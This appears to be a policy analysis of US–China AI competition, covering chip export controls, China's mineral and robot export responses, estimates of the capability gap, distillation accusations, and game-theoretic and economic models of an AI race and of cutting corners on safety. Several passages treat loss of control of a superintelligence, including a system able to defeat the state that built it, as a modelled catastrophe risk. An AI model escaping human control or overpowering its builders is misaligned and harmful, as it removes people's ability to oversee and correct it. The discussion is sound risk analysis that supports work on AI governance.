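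Running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The limit leaves room for research and small models but not frontier training. The rule adds up data centres that share work, so a company could not avoid the limit by spreading a training run across small rentals at many sites.

The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Separately, almost any shipment of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the buyer is American.

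The part of the rule about foundries had the fastest effect. A foundry must now presume that a chip from an unapproved designer is an AI chip if it has enough transistors and uses 16-nanometre technology (about ten years old) or finer. TSMC told some Chinese customers that it would halt such orders until they had licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* adds that the pause covered some smartphone chips. The rule also affects friendly countries. Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

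BIS issued the rule but announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text (BIS, 2026). Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the timing to the Huang scandal. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blames domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. As with TikTok, other governments could not easily tell what Washington wanted.

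### China's replies

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, just after the Biden administration widened its chip controls. It began controlling exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and broadened those controls in October. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

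After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, China suspended its ban on critical mineral exports for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that China had kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the US military (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Beijing can therefore tighten supply again quickly. But other countries could probably build gallium refineries sooner than China could mass-produce EUV machines, so China may lose its leverage before its rivals lose theirs.

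On 17 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the data-centre rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it still extended the minerals suspension. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce and that Beijing should instead try to persuade the friendlier parts of Trump's team. At the end of November China announced that it would require export licences for robots and their components from 29 December. UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026) reports that the ministry cited national security, so it is unclear whether this was a reply to the chip rule.

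China's slower response is to replace American chips with its own. It held back the H200 partly to make its companies buy domestic chips. A Chinese analyst in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* says Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle much of the work of running models. Another analyst in the article names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Memory is also a bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

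### Control over models

Most of the strongest American models run on servers that their developers control, so the US government can cut off foreign users with an order to one company, as it briefly did with Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. The November rule has since removed the Biden administration's general control on exporting model weights, which had never been enforced. It is unclear whether removing that control would limit another such order.

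Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing decides. A government worried about the next suspension might accept a somewhat weaker model for that reason.

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

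Outsiders can't easily check these distillation claims, because the accusers hold the logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model gained from them. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so copying on that scale probably explains little of DeepSeek's success. If distillation matters more than this suggests, chip controls alone will delay rivals less than their supporters hope.

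### How far behind China is

The capability gap is the distance between the leading developer or state and the one behind it. Hindustan Times puts Chinese developers around six months behind their American rivals but doesn't explain the figure. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published an estimate and its method, which combines scores from many tests into one index and counts the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. By this measure, the gap had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to fourteen. In spring 2026, the US testing body CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, based partly on unpublished tests. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a smaller gap.

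Epoch's method can measure a gap only once it has closed, so it gives little information about the gap today. These estimates also compare released models, and the real gap may be larger because American developers withhold some of their strongest systems, while small Chinese laboratories have to release new models constantly to raise money. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests, which makes a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it is. If progress speeds up, a constant gap in months means a growing gap in ability.

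It is harder to establish whether export controls widened the gap, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign compute made up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Past figures therefore reflect the effect of controls that Chinese companies often got around. The gap has stayed at about seven months, which is equally consistent with controls stopping China from catching up and with controls making little difference.

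The evidence of a compute shortage is stronger. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive said its lack of compute could get worse over the next two years. Executives have little reason to exaggerate such problems to their investors. CNBC, as cited by Global Times, reported a forecast that the chip curbs and efforts to limit distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

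If every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a Chinese developer that loses a quarter of its compute falls back about two and a half months. If it also loses the smuggled fifth, it falls back about five. These delays happen once, whereas slowing its growth from fourfold to threefold a year would add about two and a half months of delay every year. On these assumptions, controls on lithography and memory, which limit how fast China can make chips, would matter more in the long run than closing one rental route. This rough calculation leaves out better training methods, which Chinese laboratories have repeatedly used to get more out of limited compute.

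### Do controls help or hurt an agreement?

Supporters of export controls think the controls provide time and bargaining power. A country with a longer lead can more easily slow down for safety. The country imposing the controls also has something to offer in negotiations, because Chinese companies want the chips. An analyst in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* called the November rule a possible "fresh bargaining chip" for Trump's talks with Xi. China has already shown that controls can work this way by suspending its minerals ban as part of a truce that also cut American tariffs.

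Huang thinks the United States loses by leaving the Chinese market. He said in April that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software still depend on an American company, and the money they spend doesn't go to Huawei.

Critics also worry that the controls damage trust. The rule came out less than two months after the US and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and three days before their leaders met again. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If a Chinese official proposed a joint slowdown, colleagues would ask why the US should want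 one when it is ahead and is cutting off China's chips. An obvious answer is that it wants to stay ahead. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the first official talks on AI safety.

China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, though, as its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. Contact also continued after the November rule. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen, according to Global Times (2026). This is only weak evidence of trust, because talking about safety commits a state to much less than accepting a limit on AI development.

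Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only with an assurance that compliance will end the punishment. For chip controls to produce an agreement, Washington would have to say what China must do to have them lifted, and then be able to lift them. Congress could make lifting them difficult. The House passed a bill on remote access to chips in January 2026, and the new Congress may well want more controls. Controls written into law would be a more believable threat, but a president couldn't lift them alone as part of a deal. So far there is good evidence that controls have reduced China's access to compute, but Beijing has not publicly accepted any limit on AI development in return for chips.

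### Countries in the middle

The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory stop frontier chipmaking by themselves, but their ties to the United States constrain them. Both depend on it for their security, ASML's EUV machines contain American parts, and TSMC complied with the November rule within days. They have more leverage over the details of export controls. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments negotiated their own controls, with separate lists and licences. Taiwan's importance to chipmaking also gives other countries a reason to defend it, though that reason may weaken as TSMC carries out its promise to invest $165 billion in Arizona.

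Countries caught between rival powers can be harmed by both. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers ran short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks.

Data-centre hosts have a weaker position, because they don't make the chips and Chinese customers could look for compute in Japan or Kazakhstan instead. Data centres and cloud services accounted for more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, but Malaysia still promised to comply with the US curbs while it negotiated. In the bank CIMB's worst case, Malaysia would lose 0.19 percentage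 points of growth in 2027. Resisting might hurt it more, because Washington has said it may use import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

Singapore is trying to trade information about AI chips for easier access to them. In 2025 it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue but used only about 1% of the chips, because most of the sales were only booked there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knows how the chips that stay are used and can help US officials check, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. In return, Singapore wants "trusted access" for its own companies, which need licences that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need the same kind of records, so a host country that keeps good ones could be useful to both the United States and China.

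## Which game the AI race resembles

Chip controls can secure an agreement only if both governments would rather both hold back than both race. Even then, each might prefer to race while the other holds back. The game they are in depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: racing alone, holding back alone, both racing, and both holding back.

### Four games

| Game | Outcomes from best to worst | Prediction |
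|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Race alone, both hold back, both race, hold back alone | Both race, though both would prefer joint restraint |
| **Stag hunt** | Both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone | Both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects |
| **Chicken** | Race alone, both hold back, hold back alone, both race | One races and the other gives way |
| **Deadlock** | Race alone, both race, both hold back, hold back alone | Both race, and neither wants a deal |

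Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the story that later gave the game its name, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. A state in this position races even if it is certain its rival will hold back. An agreement has to make cheating unprofitable, for example through penalties or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

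The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Nobody wants to leave if the others stay, and nobody wants to be the last one waiting for the stag. Two states in this position can both hold back without any penalties, as long as each is confident enough about the other. (Racing alone and racing together can swap places in the ranking without changing this.)

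In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. If the AI race is like this, each state most wants to race alone but would rather give way than race against a rival that won't stop, so each has a reason to convince the other that it can't stop. In deadlock, both states prefer a race to joint restraint, so neither has reason to negotiate limits.

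Two racing states could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt in which neither trusts the other. American and Chinese developers are both pushing ahead, but that doesn't show which game their countries are in.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. If one state races alone, it wins a prize worth 1 and its rival gets 0. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize is worth 0.5 to each on average. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither state races, 10% if one does and 15% if both do. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and leaves each state with a payoff of −C. If C is 6, the gap between losing and a catastrophe is six times the gap between winning and losing.

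At C = 2, a state that races alone has a 90% chance of getting 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2, so its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Its rival gets none of the prize but faces the same 10% chance of losing 2, so its expected payoff is −0.2. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.125.

| **C = 2** | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A −0.2, B 0.7 |
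| **A races** | A 0.7, B −0.2 | A 0.125, B 0.125 |

Racing is better for A in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states end up with 0.125 when they could have had 0.5.

| **C = 6** | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A −0.6, B 0.3 |
| **A races** | A 0.3, B −0.6 | A −0.475, B −0.475 |

Now A does better by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. This is a stag hunt.

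| **C = 10** | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A −1, B −0.1 |
| **A races** | A −0.1, B −1 | A −1.075, B −1.075 |

When C = 10, restraint is the dominant strategy. Even if B races, A loses slightly less by staying out, because a second racer would raise the chance of catastrophe.

The game changes at C = 4 and C = 8.5. If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing when 0.9 − 0.1C is more than 0.5, which is when C is below 4. If its rival races, a state does better by racing too when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than −0.1C, which is when C is below 8.5. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 4 and a stag hunt when C is between 4 and 8.5. Above 8.5, both states hold back whatever they expect the other to do.

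In the stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. At C = 6, by holding back rather than racing, A gains 0.2 if B also holds back and loses 0.125 if B races. The two choices have equal expected payoffs when the chance that B holds back is 0.125 ÷ 0.325, or about 38%. Above that, A should hold back. The threshold is 64% at C = 5 and only 6% at C = 8.

A promise to hold back may not provide that confidence. At C = 6, a state that intends to race gets 0.3 if its rival holds back and −0.475 if its rival races too, so it wants its rival to hold back and would make the same promise as an honest state. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. This problem is one reason proposals for AI agreements emphasize checking compliance so strongly.

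Real states may also disagree about C. If A puts C at 2 and B puts it at 10, A races and B holds back, which gives B a payoff of −1 by its own estimate. If B instead puts C at 6, it races too, because it knows that A will. One government that takes the danger lightly is enough to prevent joint restraint, even if the other is willing to cooperate.

Small changes to the example produce the other two games. If C is 3 and a two-way race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, the game is chicken. If C is 1 and joint restraint is worth only 0.2 to each state, perhaps because it delays new medicines, the game is deadlock.

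### What turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing alone is worse for each player than joint restraint. Economists and philosophers who have modelled the AI race disagree mainly about whether that has happened.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them will eventually develop AGI, so halting is not an option. The first country to get AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Two countries at the same pace are equally likely to get AGI first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

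Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Their report's title mentions only one of these two results. Suppose coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first (x). The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost (c) is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 3, the game is a stag hunt.

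Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the table that they think supporters of racing have in mind and change one payoff at a time.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **A race is more dangerous than supporters think** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
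| **The winner may not dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| **Cooperation has benefits of its own** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first change makes a race worse but doesn't give either state a reason to stop, because racing alone is still each state's best outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument would have been stronger if they had applied the danger to a lone racer as well. The last change needs more support. States that cooperate might share safety research and agree on common tests, but states that merely hold back won't necessarily do either.

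*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. It argues that this advantage makes racing dangerous for any state that tries it. A rival that expects to become defenceless might start a war first. A system that can defeat a great power could also defeat the state that built it, and such a decisive lead probably requires progress too fast for anyone to work out how to control the system. Even if the state could control the system, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their country's democracy.

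Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They value joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. (Their printed table seems to have the two middle cells swapped. Read in the usual order, it would make cooperation dominant, which contradicts their text.) They think a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political collapse is enough for both states to prefer joint restraint. But it isn't always enough, since a lone racer in the worked example runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and still races at C = 2. How much the danger to democracy deters racing also depends on whose payoffs count, because a leader who expected to control the system might see concentrated power as a benefit.

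Another of their examples shows why a frightened state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it races, because 10% is less than 20%.

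The result depends heavily on the assumption that losing control and Chinese domination are equally bad. If China's project also had a 10% chance of losing control, the 20% would consist of a 2% chance of loss of control and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Washington would then do better to hold back if it thought losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination.

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a formula for when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. It sets the payoff from joint restraint at zero. A lone racer gains W if it keeps control of its AI and loses D if it doesn't. The change happens once the chance of losing control exceeds W ÷ (W + D). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

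### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In the RAND model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however large the shared harm. Both countries suffer this harm, c, as soon as one of them accelerates, so the second loses nothing more by accelerating too. The worked example gives a different result above C = 8.5 only because a second racer raises the risk from 10% to 15%. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

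Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model in which restraint can be the best reply to a race. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins there is none. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. The model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the two states;
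- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, written σ (sigma).

A pause here is closer to careful development than to an ordinary moratorium, because a pausing state can still win. When σ is 0.1, a racing state beats an equally capable rival that pauses about 82% of the time. It causes a catastrophe in 15% of those wins, so the total risk is about 12%. If both states race, the risk is 15%. Pausing in response to a racer therefore lowers the risk somewhat, because the pausing state might win safely.

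Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for C. If p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, a state should:

- pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least W(1 − e^−B)p ÷ (1 − s) − 1;
- pause even against a racing rival if C is at least sW(e^B − 1)p ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

For two equally capable states, p is 0.5 and the thresholds come out as follows.

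| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Only racing is stable if C is below | Both outcomes are stable if C is | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

The three columns correspond to three of their four "worlds", called Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the stag hunt. In the fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. This requires a large capability gap, which allows the leader to be careful, while the state behind may see the pause as its only chance. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

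In Roussel and colleagues' model of two competing states, σ changes how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. When σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a state that races against an equally capable pausing rival wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. This doubling has a bigger effect than cutting the winner's advantage by 30%. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. But one of the two states always wins in their equations, however high σ is, so the finding is better read as showing that states have less reason to race when speed matters less to who wins.

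The 15% is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The typical researcher put the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%. These estimates cover how AI will turn out overall, whereas the model's figure should cover only the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. If careful development also carries some risk, the model overstates the benefit of pausing.

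Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, statements by experts, the creation of national safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. But a poll that finds people are worried about AI doesn't measure how they would weigh a catastrophe against losing to China. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper for general readers from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, Roussel and colleagues treat as a separate question whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold.

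### The case for racing

People who want their country to race can accept these models and put different numbers in them, and some of their arguments are good.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI might never catch up. He thought arms control would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a state that has held back on AGI has nothing to retaliate with, unlike a nuclear power that holds its fire. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both at length and disagrees with them.

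If they are right, holding back alone is much worse. Suppose that in the worked example the loser gets −1 instead of 0, because the winner dominates it. At C = 6, a state that holds back alone then expects −1.5. Two racing states expect −0.9 each, since each has an even chance of being dominated. Racing alone still brings 0.3 and joint restraint 0.5, so the game is still a stag hunt, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues. But a state needs to be 75% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 38%. Someone who thinks China is 60% likely to keep an agreement could accept that the race is a stag hunt and still choose to race.

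The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of what a state should fear most. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring Nazi rule to a chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and destroy humanity. The scientists went ahead after calculating that the chance was very small.

Another argument for racing, also made for export controls, is that a country with a long lead can use the time to work on safety. Suppose this halves a lone racer's risk in the original example, from 10% to 5%. At C = 6, racing alone is now worth 0.65, more than the 0.5 from joint restraint, but if the rival is already racing, staying out is still better than joining. This changes the game from a stag hunt to chicken. The careful leader should race and its rival should give way, which makes sense if everyone agrees who the careful leader is. If Washington and Beijing each think they are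 the careful leader, both will race and they will get the worst outcome.

The leader would also have to keep its lead and then use it for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. They also argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. The lead would have to be long enough to make up for that lost time and still allow the pause at the end. American developers are perhaps seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which may not be enough for both.

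Supporters of racing may think the risk is small. If the chances of catastrophe in the worked example were 1% and 1.5%, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma until C reached 49. Critics can reply that human extinction is easily 49 times as bad as losing a contest for power. But a leader who expects AI to cure most diseases, including their own, may put a very high value on winning. That lowers C, because C is measured against the prize. Neither side can settle the disagreement by experiment before the systems exist.

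Faster development also has benefits for everyone. AGI might speed up medical research and economic growth, and safety researchers may need powerful models to study and to help with their work. If so, joint restraint is less valuable than it looks, and the game could even be deadlock. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models can help safety research, but argue that many of the remaining problems are social, such as keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, or reaching an agreement that stops the loser of a race from starting a war. The legislatures and diplomats who work on such problems don't speed up at the same rate as AI development.

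They doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else, because its lead might be too small. A state that could dominate rivals many steps behind it in capability might be unable to dominate one that was a single step behind. If they are right, losing the race is less frightening and winning it less attractive. Lowering W in the Roussel model has the same effect, since it reduces both thresholds for a pause.

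Finally, supporters of racing may say that the rival is going to race anyway. That is a claim about what the rival will do, and if it is certain, a state in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they find that assumption unrealistic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. (The overlap in names is no accident. Leonard Dung is also a co-author of the Roussel paper, so the three works are not independent.)

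There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's plan is not a national policy. Beijing can point to much stronger signals from Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Trump's line from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Each statement gives Chinese officials a reason to think the United States is less likely to hold back. At C = 6 in the original example, they would start racing once they put the chance of US restraint below 38%, even if they had not planned to race before.

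## Models of cutting corners on safety

Two states that are both racing can still differ in how careful they are. One might test each new model for six months and the other for a week. Two-by-two games leave out this choice. Rendall and colleagues think fear of falling behind could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Economists and political scientists have modelled how much safety competitors would give up for speed, and what makes them give up more.

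### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that later work has built on. (A journal version followed in 2016.) It has five rules:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, c.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
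4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers do no harm.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team loses if a rival wins, from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. In the earlier worked example, where winning was worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C, enmity is 1 ÷ (1 + C), or about 0.14 when C is 6.

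A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping them. Nobody knows how to convert a lead in months, such as the estimated seven months between American and Chinese developers, into these units.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. A team's safety level is the chance that its AI works, so winning this way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is worth 1 − e to the laggard if it works. The laggard therefore prefers to overtake if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

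| Enmity | Disaster risk with a lead of 0.1 | With a lead of 0.2 | With a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| **0.5** | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| **0.2** | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety of 0.7, the laggard can win with safety just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.35 it would get if the leader won. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets about 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to overtake.

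Both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the laggard could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the teams would need some way to enforce a deal.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case, which they call public information, with two others. With private information, a team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With no information, it knows neither, perhaps because nobody can tell which line of research will work.

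They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ (mu). When μ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, safety is μ ÷ 2e with no information. With private information, it is a team's own capability divided by 1 + e. Both have a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these average disaster risks:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
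|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because no team can find out that it is weak and needs to take risks to win. According to the paper's conclusion, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other, but the third row is an exception, which the paper's analysis includes. Disaster is likely under private information only if the winner is weak, which means that both teams were weak, whereas under public information it is likely whenever the teams are closely matched, however strong they are.

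*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the rule that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets by how much. A state with score k whose rival has score k′ wins with probability exp(mk) ÷ (exp(mk) + exp(mk′)). A state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, after the deduction for safety, wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

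Learning a rival's capability can then make states more careful or less careful. If they discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners, and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. If they discover that they are close, each may drop its precautions to get in front. The incentive to do so is strong when a tiny lead guarantees victory. When luck matters more, giving up a little safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so close rivals become more careful. States that can't see each other's capability respond less, because a weak state still doesn't know whether it is far behind.

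In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6. When m is infinite, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases for the same μ and enmity, so the difference almost disappears again. The claim that openness about capabilities is dangerous therefore holds only for some races.

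It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), suggested that the race would be highly decisive if developers could reach transformative AI by adding compute to known methods, and less decisive if they still had to find the right method among many. AI companies' enormous spending on data centres suggests that they consider compute very important, though a new method could still change which developers are ahead.

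Emery-Xu and colleagues also give two historical examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing how many it had. The US Air Force believed the boasts, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible information about the real gap might have prevented some of this buildup. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the US government that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. These cases show how the two effects might work, but the states also had other reasons to build missiles and rockets.

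### More competitors

With public information, adding teams to the 2013 model always raises the risk, because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. When μ and enmity are both 1, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. With no information, it rises from 50% to 80%.

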